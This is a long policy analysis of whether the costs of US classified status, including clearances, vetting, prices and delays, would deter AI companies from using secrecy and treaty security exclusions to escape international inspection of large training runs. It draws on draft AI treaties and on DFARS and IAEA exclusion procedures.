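# Do the costs of classified work deter AI companies from using secrecy to escape international inspection?

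## What classified status is and why it matters for AI inspections

Classified information is information that a government official has formally ruled must stay secret to protect national security. The United States classifies it at one of three levels: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Private companies hold a lot of it because the government buys weapons, satellites and software from them and has to share secrets with them so they can do the work. A company, site or project has "classified status", which is shorthand rather than a legal category, if it does classified work under government security rules.

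Classified status could matter a great deal if governments ever agree to restrain artificial intelligence. An agreement would probably limit or monitor the largest training runs, the computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce a new AI model. It would also let inspectors into the data centres and companies that carry them out. Few governments would open everything to inspectors, so they would probably want a security exclusion, a treaty provision that lets a state keep inspectors away from activities, places or information it declares important to national security. Such a provision gives an AI company a reason to seek the same protection for its own work. A company is gaming the agreement when it seeks classified status or a security exclusion mainly to avoid inspection, and not because the work needs secrecy.

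One reply to this worry is that classified work is too burdensome for a company to take on just to escape inspection. The company must use government-vetted staff, keep most foreign nationals away from the work, give up some freedom to publish and sell, and let officials set rules for its premises and computers. The reply is plausible, but it is a prediction about company behavior that nobody can yet observe.

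As of December 2026, no international inspection regime for AI exists. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research and testing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates compulsory hardware inventories for data centres as hardly feasible for now, because they require a central body with the power to demand them. In September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (IANS, 2026). That month the two governments were discussing a much smaller step, a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and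 China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*), which would not give anyone the right to enter a building.

### What inspectors would look at

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and would require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility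 open to physical inspection.

Monitoring at those facilities is continuous. The possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare what their chips are doing, and the coalition's technical body can have a declared job rerun to check the declaration. A company that wants to train above 10²² FLOP must also show all its training code and data under supervision and supply copies of the model on request, including the finished one. It must then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Although inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, a Chinese official could veto an American developer's next model.

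Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, assumes a milder agreement between the United States and China that sets no caps. Each side must declare in advance any training run above a set size, and failing to do so is a breach. Companies keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a jointly governed secretariat compares them with chip inventories. Inspectors visit only when the evidence suggests non-compliance, and then under managed access. This means they work within agreed limits, such as covers over some equipment or a fixed route through the building, so that they can answer their question without learning other secrets.

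A design from Uppsala University falls somewhere between. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties and proposes starting with remote monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports and patterns in cloud use. Inspectors would visit a site when something looks odd or when a state asks, and would also visit the largest facilities routinely. These designs are fairly typical. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a site it suspects.

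### Whether the proposals exempt secret work

None of the three designs contains a full security exclusion. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest. Its verification methods depend on how sensitive a site is for national security, so a sensitive facility might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies and militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", but they maintain that someone must still verify that those centres do no dangerous AI work.

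The voting rules matter as much as the access rules. In the same draft, a challenge inspection needs consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. The United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whatever exclusions the text contains. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member council, so no state can stop an inspection alone.

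Daley provides no exclusion either, but sees why states would want one, because a monitor who studies a cluster closely enough to check a training run may also learn which facilities support national security work. The Uppsala design leaves the terms of access to be decided later. By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes monitoring devices for government and military data centres too, and suggests that checking those could matter more than checking commercial ones. These data centres could stay cut off from outside networks and release only a minimal statement that they had complied. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on verification hardware, leaves open whether military AI would be exempt, which affects how robust the checks need to be.

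The security exclusion is therefore an assumption about what governments would insist on, and no drafter has explicitly offered it to them. The assumption seems safe. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley recounts that the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checking. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored the trucks that came out. They could weigh and scan the trucks, but they were not allowed into the plant.

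Gaming is also possible under a partial exclusion. If sensitive sites get fewer foreign visitors, a company that wants fewer will want its site to count as sensitive.

### Clearances

A company needs two kinds of government ruling to do classified work in the United States. A facility clearance is a ruling that the company may have access to classified information, and a personnel clearance is the equivalent for an individual. A facility clearance covers the company and not just a building, so the regulation's term, "entity eligibility determination", is more accurate. A company that holds a facility clearance is called a cleared contractor. A company seeking a facility clearance cannot apply on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

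A clearance requires a company to protect the government's secrets, but it does not by itself keep inspectors out. The government would have to decide separately, in its dealings with other states, to exclude them under a treaty. A company trying to use secrecy to escape inspection would need both the clearance and the exclusion.

Information normally becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but American law treats certain nuclear information as "born secret", classified from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. This doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites as a precedent for classifying frontier AI research. If Congress applied the doctrine to AI, developers would have to bear the burdens of secrecy whether they wanted to or not, so those burdens would not deter them from using secrecy to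 escape inspection.

Many companies also want classified work for ordinary reasons. AI laboratories increasingly have to handle classified information when they work with government agencies, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Without a way to vet staff, they cannot bid for classified contracts or read classified intelligence about threats to their own systems. A facility clearance is therefore not evidence of gaming. Whether a company is gaming depends on its main motive, which outsiders will often be unable to establish. A company that takes a defence contract for the money may also be content to see inspectors turned away.

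### The claim and its three versions

Stated carefully, the claim is that for nearly every AI company the burdens of classified status exceed what the company would gain by avoiding inspection, so that few will seek the status for that reason. A rough inequality shows what it depends on. Gaming pays when

p × s × L > C

where L is the loss that full inspection would cause the company, s is the share of its computing that inspectors can no longer reach, p is the chance that the government grants the status and stands by the exclusion, and C is the cost of the status. The claim says that C is nearly always the larger side.

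L has two parts. One is the harm an honest company suffers when inspectors see its code, data and methods. The other is the value of doing something the agreement forbids, which only a company willing to cheat would count. This second part is smaller under a milder agreement like Daley's, which forbids little beyond concealment, but it could be enormous under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

C should include only the extra cost of using the exclusion for classified work. A cleared contractor with genuine defence business already employs vetted staff and follows the rules for classified work, so bringing one more project under them may cost it fairly little. A company with no defence work would have to get staff vetted and set up procedures to meet those rules from scratch.

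The classified share of a company's computing is the part under classification rules. The shielded share is the part that inspectors cannot reach as a result, and it can be much bigger. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Suppose a building has 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 run a classified job. If the government closes the whole building to inspectors, the classified share of the building's computing is 5 per cent and the shielded share is 100 per cent. If it closes only a locked room holding those 5,000 chips, both shares are 5 per cent.

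For this reason the claim comes in three versions, which can differ in truth.

- **The whole company becomes classified.** All its computing is out of reach, but the burdens fall on every employee, product and publication. A company that sells to the public around the world could hardly live like that, and the claim is at its most convincing here.
- **One site becomes classified.** The burdens fall on the people and machines at that site, while the rest of the company carries on as before. Whether this pays depends on what the company puts there. A site that holds a small defence team shields very little, and one that holds the main training cluster shields nearly everything an inspector would want to see.
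- **One project becomes classified.** The costs are lowest, since they attach to one contract and the people on it. If the exclusion also stops at the project, the company gains little unless the project is itself the training run it wants to hide. If the exclusion spreads to the hardware that the project shares with commercial work, the company gets a large shield for a small price.

A company that wanted to use classified status to avoid inspection would pick the cheapest arrangement that covers what it wants to hide. People who say that the costs of secrecy will deter companies usually seem to assume that all of a company's work would become classified.

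The word "few" can also mislead here. Only a handful of companies train the largest models. If one of them shielded its main cluster from inspection, the agreement would have a serious gap, even though the claim could still be true of nearly every AI company.

### What others have written

No published work appears to test the claim, or to argue for or against it in this form. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would include gaming. Much of the verification literature focuses on cheating by states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that evasion comes from well-resourced states, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, seek checks that work against a state determined to conceal non-compliance. The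 working draft on verification hardware treats a government and all its domestic companies as one colluding party. Because this assumes that a company and the officials who could shelter it want the same thing, it leaves out the company that uses its government's secrecy rules for its own ends while the government complies in good faith or doesn't look very hard.

The closest thing to a case against the claim is indirect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how AI companies now present themselves as essential to national security, and notes that Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed that the government supply classified threat intelligence. Companies that move towards secret work voluntarily evidently do not find its burdens prohibitive. But these companies had no inspectors to avoid, so their behaviour is evidence about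 the size of C and tells us little about whether companies would use secrecy to escape inspection.

There is better evidence that companies dislike inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The convention still has no standing inspection regime, though disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed. A company that wants to keep inspectors out may find lobbying against an inspection agreement cheaper than any kind of classified status.

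## Who grants classified status and a security exclusion

A company in the United States cannot exempt its own work from inspection. Government officials would have to clear the company to hold classified information, classify the relevant information, and exclude the site or project from inspection. These decisions fall under separate rules, and one favourable decision does not oblige officials to make the others. The chance that the government grants the status and upholds the exclusion, which is p in the inequality p × s × L > C, depends on all three decisions.

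### The facility clearance

The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for private organisations that receive classified information from federal agencies, governs facility clearances. It requires a company to have a sponsor. A company can be sponsored at any stage, even during bidding, as long as it must see classified information to take part.

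Five federal bodies can grant the clearance: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The responsible body must find that the company needs classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the United States or a foreign government, and that giving it access is consistent with national security. The company must also be in the United States and organised under American law, have a record of honest dealing, be free of excessive foreign control, and have senior managers whom the government can clear.

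A company's clearance is supposed to last only as long as the company needs classified information. After that, officials may terminate the clearance, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as they instruct. An agency can also request a narrower clearance for a single contract if it describes a compelling need and formally accepts the risk, and officials end that clearance when the need ends. So a company could not count on getting cleared early and holding the clearance in reserve until a treaty took effect.

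These conditions would stop a company that has nothing to offer the government but not do much to stop a leading AI developer, because none of them concerns the company's reasons for wanting the work. A cleared weapons maker that wants a good model in its product can sponsor the developer as a subcontractor, and it has no duty to ask about the developer's views on inspection. Apart from the time and money the process takes, the developer's main hurdle is finding a real contract.

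Even then, the clearance covers only the government's secrets, and the company's own commercial data stays as unclassified as before.

### Classifying the company's own work

Only a federal official with written authority can decide in the first place that information is secret. When employees of cleared companies mark documents Secret or Top Secret, they are applying decisions that officials have already made. For example, a new document that paraphrases a secret report takes the report's marking. For most projects, the employees work from a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that are secret, at what level and for how long. The agency that awarded the contract makes the final decision on what the guide covers.

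The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classification across the federal government, limits what the official can classify. The information must fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or scientific matters related to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. A frontier AI model might well meet both conditions. The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it, which is a harder condition to meet.

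The NISPOM is stricter about information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract. Such information is eligible for classification only if it meets two conditions:

- It incorporates classified information to which the government had earlier given the contractor access.
- The government owns it at least in part, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.

Suppose a company trains a model with its own money on public and licensed data. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model, fail both conditions because they contain no government secrets and the government neither owns nor ordered them. No official could classify them under the manual, no matter how dangerous the model is or how much the company wants the protection.

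Suppose an intelligence agency has the company train a copy of the model further on secret reports. The manual does not mention model weights, but a model can reproduce parts of what it was trained on, so officials would probably treat the copy as incorporating the reports. Only the copy would then be classified. This would not help a company hide a large training run, because the run that a treaty would limit is the one that produced the original, and it used no secrets.

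The company would have a much stronger case for classified status if an agency commissioned the whole training run. The weights would then be produced for the government under a classified contract, and the agency's classification guide would determine how much of the project was secret. An agency could also try to acquire rights in an existing model. Acquiring them would satisfy the executive order's ownership condition, but on a plain reading the model would still fail the manual's requirement that it incorporate classified information. Either route requires an agency to sign an agreement.

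A company can start the classification process itself. If it believes that its own information should be classified, it must protect the information accordingly, mark it as awaiting a decision, and submit it to an interested agency. The company could therefore mark its own work as secret for a time, but that marking binds only the company and gives nobody a reason under a treaty to turn an inspector away.

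The exception is "Restricted Data", nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the moment it is created. It covers the design of nuclear weapons and the making and use of the nuclear material that goes into weapons and reactors. The Department of Energy may classify it even if a private party generated it without government money or secrets. The exception would not cover an ordinary commercial model, because it applies only to nuclear content. It might cover a model that had worked out how to build a warhead, or at least what the model wrote about it.

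The government can also hold secrets about a model that is not itself secret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The results would be the government's own information, and officials could classify them without classifying the model's weights. But if officials shared the results with the developer, and the developer used them to retrain the model, the new version might arguably incorporate classified information.

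### Excluding inspectors

The United States already has a working procedure for keeping international inspectors away from defence contractors. The procedure is part of the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which the country declares peaceful nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors may then ask to visit the places where those activities go on. The protocol lets the United States exclude activities, places and information with "direct national security significance" without the IAEA's consent.

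A clause in some defence contracts requires contractors to tell the Department of Defense if they have to report any activity under the protocol. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rules, sets out what happens next. Under its *National security exclusion*, the programme manager, the official in charge of the project, can either assess whether and how inspectors could have access, or write a justification for excluding them and send it to the treaty office.

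The company supplies facts but does not choose between these outcomes. Under the clause, the Department of Defense tells the contractor if it applies an exclusion at the contractor's location. When it proposed the reporting requirement, the Department of Defense (2008) expected about 300 notices a year, each taking one hour. That is a trivial amount of work, but the estimate leaves out the cost of having a defence contract at all.

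The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) sets out how officials should decide. They should rely on managed access as far as possible and exclude inspectors only where managed access would not protect the department's interests. That order of preference is sensible, but the rules favour exclusion when officials cannot reach a decision. If officials lack information they need to decide, they exclude the facility until they have it. If the treaty's deadlines run out while agencies still disagree, the department's representatives must apply the exclusion until the disagreement is settled. A contractor could therefore benefit from answering questions slowly.

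The instruction describes an exclusion as a right of any lead agency with national security interests at stake, not just the Department of Defense. The lead agencies it names are the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and State, the CIA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Other agencies can object through an interagency process, but a company would still need only one of the six to take up its case.

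The exclusion also extends beyond classified work. It covers programmes related to national security that the department funds, and the instruction's definition of protected information includes unclassified information. A company with an unclassified defence research contract could in principle qualify for the exclusion without holding a facility clearance. If an AI treaty copied this approach, some companies could avoid inspection without taking on the burdens of secrecy, so those burdens would not deter them from misusing the exclusion.

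The department may also exclude a facility that is not its own if inspecting it could expose a defence site or activity nearby or associated with it. If a small classified job ran in a large commercial data centre, officials would first try to manage inspectors' access around the chips it used. If they judged that this could not protect the job, the department alone could exclude the whole building from inspection.

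None of this automatically applies to AI. When the Department of Defense created the contractor clause in 2009, it limited the clause to research contracts and major weapons programmes that involve nuclear or radiological materials or nuclear power technology. The DFARS's *Contract clause* (2026) keeps that limit, so an AI treaty would need its own clause.

The department can also rewrite such procedures quickly, through memoranda from a procurement official. It has been issuing revised working versions of the procurement rules this way since December 2025, according to *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* (2025), published under the department's newer name, the Department of War. It issued the revised version of the part containing the IAEA procedure in February 2026. Negotiators who wanted a narrow exclusion would be wise to put the limits in the treaty itself, where a memorandum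 could not loosen them.

### How easily officials might agree

An agency may want a security exclusion to protect its own secrets. A Department of the Navy instruction denies the IAEA access to programmes that the Navy sponsors or funds, or that others carry out on its behalf, unless the Navy approves access beforehand. The rule is meant to protect the Navy's secrets, but it also helps a contractor that would rather not be inspected. An intelligence agency that ran its analysis on a commercial cluster would have a similar reason to keep foreign inspectors out. Because that reason would be genuine, the agency would have little cause to look into the company's motives.

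Most of the safeguards test the official's reasons for classifying, while gaming concerns the company's reasons. For example, Section 1.7 of the White House order of 2009 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An official who classified a training run purely to hide a treaty violation might well break this rule, but classifying the same run because an enemy could learn from it would not, even if the company had lobbied for the contract to escape inspection.

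Enforcement of section 1.7 is weak. The order provides for sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal, against people who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of it. But the agency head applies them, and the agency itself may have wanted the secrecy. The order gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court. Someone would also have to prove what the official intended, and the official can usually point to a plausible security reason.

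The order also provides a way to challenge classification decisions, which the manual extends to contractors. A company that thinks its information is wrongly classified can complain to the agency and, if it gets no response within 120 days, appeal to an interagency panel. This works only when the holder of the information wants it released. A company that was happy with the secrecy would not complain, and the rivals and foreign inspectors who might complain would not have seen the information.

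Officials can also grant broad secrecy less deliberately, through classification guides. When President Obama signed the order, agencies were using more than two thousand guides, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that has long monitored government secrecy. A guide that made "training methods" secret for one project would require the company's staff to mark every document describing them. The NISPOM lets contractors, with official permission, advise on the classification instructions for their own contracts. There are good reasons to consult the company, which often understands the technology better than the agency does, but this also gives a company that wants broad secrecy a chance to argue for it.

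Officials do seem to classify too much. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* called overclassification "rampant" and argued that Democratic and Republican administrations had both exploited it. The institute litigates for open government, so "rampant" may overstate the problem. Still, the government recognizes the problem in its own rules. Under the order, officials are not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and the manual requires contractors' staff who mark documents to have regular training that stresses avoiding overclassification.

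This evidence, however, concerns the government's own information. An official who carelessly overclassifies reports has no power under the manual to classify a model that a company trained privately. Overclassification could seriously help a company escape inspection only after an agency has brought the model or the training run into a government project. Secrecy could then spread through habit and the guide's wording to much more of the project than anyone had decided to protect.

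Congress might notice an abuse, and the government must submit its nuclear declarations to Congress before they go to the IAEA. But legislators are finding it harder to get information directly from contractors. Wakeman (2026) reported in November, in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, that a new presidential order requires companies to report congressional requests and to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged. Companies that refuse risk losing their contracts. A legislator who suspected that a defence project served mainly to keep inspectors out would therefore have trouble getting the documents to prove it.

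### Whether the government would want to help

A company therefore needs a willing government to game the exclusion, or at least one that does not look closely. It cannot sponsor itself, classify its own weights or turn inspectors away under a treaty. How well this prevents gaming depends on what the government wants, and there are signs that it could be quite accommodating to the largest AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes a presidential memorandum that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres behind them, from foreign adversaries. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, some of the inspectors in those data centres would be Chinese.

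The government also has reasons to refuse. It would have signed the treaty because it wanted to see inside foreign data centres, and every security exclusion it claimed at home would make it harder to object when China claimed one. It might also distrust the company. The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* lets the defence secretary and a few other senior officials bar a supplier from national security systems to reduce supply chain risk, after a formal risk assessment. If they limit disclosure of their reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the decision in a bid protest or in federal court.

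A company that relied on secrecy would be exposed to such changes of mind, because officials can remove a security exclusion as well as grant one. If its main cluster would fail an inspection, the company could hardly refuse their later demands. This dependence belongs in C, although it doesn't appear in any clearance rule.

So p probably varies enormously between companies. A small developer with no defence customers would struggle to find a sponsor, let alone an agency willing to defend an exclusion to a treaty partner. If a company trains one of the world's best models for the Pentagon, officials might propose the exclusion themselves. Government reluctance would then not stop the company from using secrecy to escape inspection, and only the costs of classified work could deter it.

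## Clearing the company and its staff

A company that has found a sponsor still has to get itself and its employees cleared, and this is where C, the cost of classified status, begins to rise. The process takes a lot of time, though the fees are low. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs it for the Pentagon and many civilian agencies. It vets companies, investigates individuals and checks on contractors after they are cleared.

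### The company

Suppose an AI laboratory with no defence business is about to join a classified project as a subcontractor. The sponsor sends DCSA a request, and the laboratory submits documents on its ownership, legal structure and management. Under the NISPOM, the manual in the Code of Federal Regulations, the laboratory must also name people for three posts, and the government must clear each of them to the same level as the company:

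- The senior management official answers for everything the cleared company does and cannot pass that responsibility to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified information from day to day.
- The insider threat official runs a programme to spot employees who might leak or steal secrets.

One person can hold more than one of these posts. If the laboratory wants to process classified information on its own computers, it also needs a systems security manager. With rare exceptions, everyone in these posts must be a US citizen.

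Other directors, executives and majority owners need either a clearance or a formal exclusion, in which the board resolves that the person will see no classified information and cannot harm the company's classified work. The laboratory can therefore leave much of its leadership uncleared, but it cannot exclude the senior manager. A chief executive who holds that post could hold up the whole company's clearance by refusing to answer questions about debts, drugs and foreign friends.

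DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 per cent of companies within 14 days of receiving their documents, and the rest within 30. It can grant an interim clearance while it completes its checks.

### The employee

The laboratory can put forward the researchers it needs for a bid while its own clearance is still in progress. Each researcher must need classified information to work on the contract. They prove their citizenship, give fingerprints and fill in a long questionnaire about matters such as past addresses, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record. The security officer checks that the form is complete but may not use the answers for anything else. Investigators then search records and conduct any necessary interviews, and some agencies add a polygraph test. If nothing adverse has turned up, officials can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, before the investigation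 ends. They can also withdraw it, and the researcher has no right of appeal.

A researcher with a clearance can read only the secrets needed for the job, and only after attending a security briefing and signing a non-disclosure agreement with the government rather than the employer. The company must report anyone who refuses to sign. It must also report anyone who no longer wants a clearance, and give the person's reason.

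Vetting continues for as long as the person holds the clearance. DCSA used to reinvestigate people every few years, but it ended nearly all of these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated searches of official and commercial records produce an alert when something changes. In the Executive Gov article *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reports that, after complaints from contractors, DCSA is gathering more information on how it handles these alerts. About 948,000 industry employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of everyone in the system, according to the same article.

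The employer must also monitor its staff. It must report adverse information about cleared employees (though not rumour), suspicious approaches to them, and any loss of classified material. It must also keep a graduated scale of punishments for security lapses. American courts have protected companies from defamation claims over reports that the rules require. Defence contractors are used to this, but researchers at an AI laboratory might find it intrusive, and some would probably decline to take part.

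A cleared company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result to the government. DCSA conducts reviews too, sometimes unannounced, and may examine employees and every area under the company's control. So a company that used classified status to keep foreign inspectors out would have to admit American ones. But DCSA checks how well the company protects secrets and doesn't look for forbidden training runs, so this matters less than it might seem.

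### The rule against a reserve of cleared staff

The NISPOM forbids a company from clearing its whole research staff in advance so that it can assign them to secret work as needed. Companies must limit their clearance requests to the minimum number of people they need to carry out their contracts efficiently, and may not use requests "to establish a cache of cleared employees".

This rule causes little difficulty for a shipyard whose engineers spend years on the same submarine, but AI laboratories often move researchers between projects at short notice. If a classified training run keeps failing and the person who best understands the fault has no clearance, the laboratory can either apply for one and wait or have its cleared staff try to describe the problem without revealing anything secret, and both hinder the research.

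The rule still leaves a laboratory some flexibility. A researcher who leaves a classified project can return to secret work later without a new investigation, as long as they have stayed with the company and remain eligible, the old investigation is still current, and nothing new and adverse has come to light. The laboratory can also apply for a clearance for a recruit who has accepted a written offer, if the job will start within 45 days of the clearance being granted, and it can hire people who already hold clearances. After a few contracts, a laboratory would have a fair number of staff whom it could move in and out of secret work.

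The rule therefore mainly affects when a company can get its staff cleared. If an agency commissioned the company's main training run as a classified project, the company could justify clearing everyone who had to work on it. But it could not get them cleared in advance, as a precaution against a treaty taking effect, just as it could not get its own clearance that way.

### Prices and waiting times

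DCSA's published prices for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 are the same as the previous year's, though the agency had first expected to raise them by 10 per cent (DCSA, 2025).

| Service | Price to the Pentagon, including the decision on eligibility | Price to other agencies, investigation only |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation for Top Secret (Tier 5) | $6,240 | $5,890 |
| Investigation for Secret (Tier 3) | $735 | $455 |
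| Continuous vetting, per person per month | $7.90 | $6.95 |

DCSA adds $990 if it has to make inquiries abroad, as it often would for AI researchers, and $1,056 if a Secret-level case requires an extra interview. Top Secret investigations for 1,000 employees would cost the Pentagon about $6.2 million, and continuous vetting would add about $95,000 a year. These sums would be small for a company that trains frontier models.

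The company would not normally have to pay for the clearance investigation. DCSA bills government agencies for investigations and continuous vetting, under agreements between agencies. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists both as costs to the employer, along with the wait for a clearance and the fixed overhead of being a cleared facility. Only the last two are real costs to the employer.

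Waits have become much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council reports that in April to June 2026 the average investigation took 82 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret. Without the slowest tenth of cases, which the council left out until this year, the high-risk average was 67 days, down from 157 three quarters earlier. These figures cover the whole government, not only contractors.

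The whole process, of which the investigation is one stage, took an average of 148 days for high-risk cases in January to March 2026, against a target of 75 days. That average excludes the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA's pending caseload fell from about 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 by the spring of 2026, but then rose to about 121,000 in one quarter. The council warned that the increase could slow investigations again.

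The true waits may be longer. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the statistics for the spring of 2024 and found that many were inaccurate or incomplete, partly because DCSA made a calculation error. It also found that official figures left out some of the time people spend in the first phase, before the investigation begins.

Background checks may also get shorter. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is using AI to make very small decisions, which it passes up to a human. The agency may well have cut some steps to hours, but the average high-risk investigation that quarter still took nearly three months.

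Waiting for a well-paid researcher's clearance can cost a company far more than the investigation. Suppose a laboratory hires an engineer for a Top Secret project at a total cost of $500,000 a year. If the engineer can do nothing useful for 148 days, the laboratory loses about $200,000, more than thirty times the price of the investigation. The loss would be smaller in practice because the laboratory would find the engineer other work. Most leading AI developers have plenty of unclassified research, so they are well placed to absorb the delay.

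### Companies that the process puts off

The largest recent study of these burdens is MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). The Pentagon's intelligence and security office paid MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, to find out which security rules slow down defence purchasing. Between July and November 2025, researchers held interviews and focus groups and sent out online questionnaires. They promised participants anonymity because some companies feared losing contracts if they complained. The researchers then sorted the answers by theme and calculated simple statistics, such as averages.

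The report describes its findings as based on the experience of 6,734 companies, but only 105 organisations gave data:

- 65 defence contractors, made up of 28 small, 7 medium-sized and 18 large businesses and 12 academic institutions.
- 5 "nontraditional" contractors, which MITRE defines as organisations that have done no defence work in the past year.
- 21 firms that sell security services to other companies, and which represent 3,269 of them.
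- 14 industry councils and consortiums, which represent 3,360 companies.

The headline figure is the sum of 105, 3,269 and 3,360. About 98 per cent of the companies in it were represented only by an adviser or trade body that spoke about their problems. Some may be counted more than once, since a company can belong to two councils and also hire a security firm. A sample of 105 organisations is still respectable for a study of this kind, and the councils probably know what their members complain about. But the sample cannot show what share of American companies the process puts off.

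MITRE identified 74 problems. Most arose from how officials interpreted and applied the rules, and few came from the law itself. Many participants complained of a "checklist mentality" at DCSA and said that its regional offices reached different decisions on the same facts. According to MITRE, this makes companies less willing to bid. Officials who did not understand a company's technology could also make impractical demands. They told one space company to build two launchpads, one for commercial customers and one for the government.

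Finding a sponsor was a particular obstacle. Contracting officers often did not know how to sponsor a company or preferred to leave it to the big contractors, who in turn preferred subcontractors that were already cleared. The form that normally proves a company's need for classified information was rarely issued before the government awarded the contract. A newcomer could thus be unable to get a clearance without classified work, for which nobody would consider it until it was cleared. Companies that joined a large contractor's project instead had to accept lower profit margins, and some worried about exposing their intellectual property.

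Companies faced more delays after they found a sponsor. Government interviewees told MITRE that more than half of companies' first submissions contained errors or gaps, while companies said that DCSA pointed out the errors one at a time. Cleared companies must also report changes in their management, ownership or sites. DCSA could take from a few days to more than a year to approve such a report, and the company could not file another in the meantime. Some companies saved up their changes to avoid being locked out. These delays would be awkward for an AI company that was adding executives, investors and data centres every few months.

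The study has two weaknesses that bias it in opposite directions. Participants knew that MITRE would recommend changes, so they had reason to stress the burdens, and MITRE deliberately sought the industry's view over the government's. But the study includes almost none of the companies that were most put off. MITRE tried to recruit more nontraditional contractors, but many were not seeking defence work and saw no point in taking part. The study also left out most of the vetting of individuals, which was already under reform, so it provides little evidence about the part of the process that researchers would find most intrusive.

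An earlier Naval Postgraduate School study, *Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023), reached similar conclusions from interviews with government security specialists and companies with five to 80,000 employees. Its partners included the defence technology company Anduril and the aircraft developer Hermeus. The study found that the complexity of the process, its outdated policies and its jargon made small companies less eager to work for the government. The expense often led those companies to work under a large contractor and use its clearance and premises.

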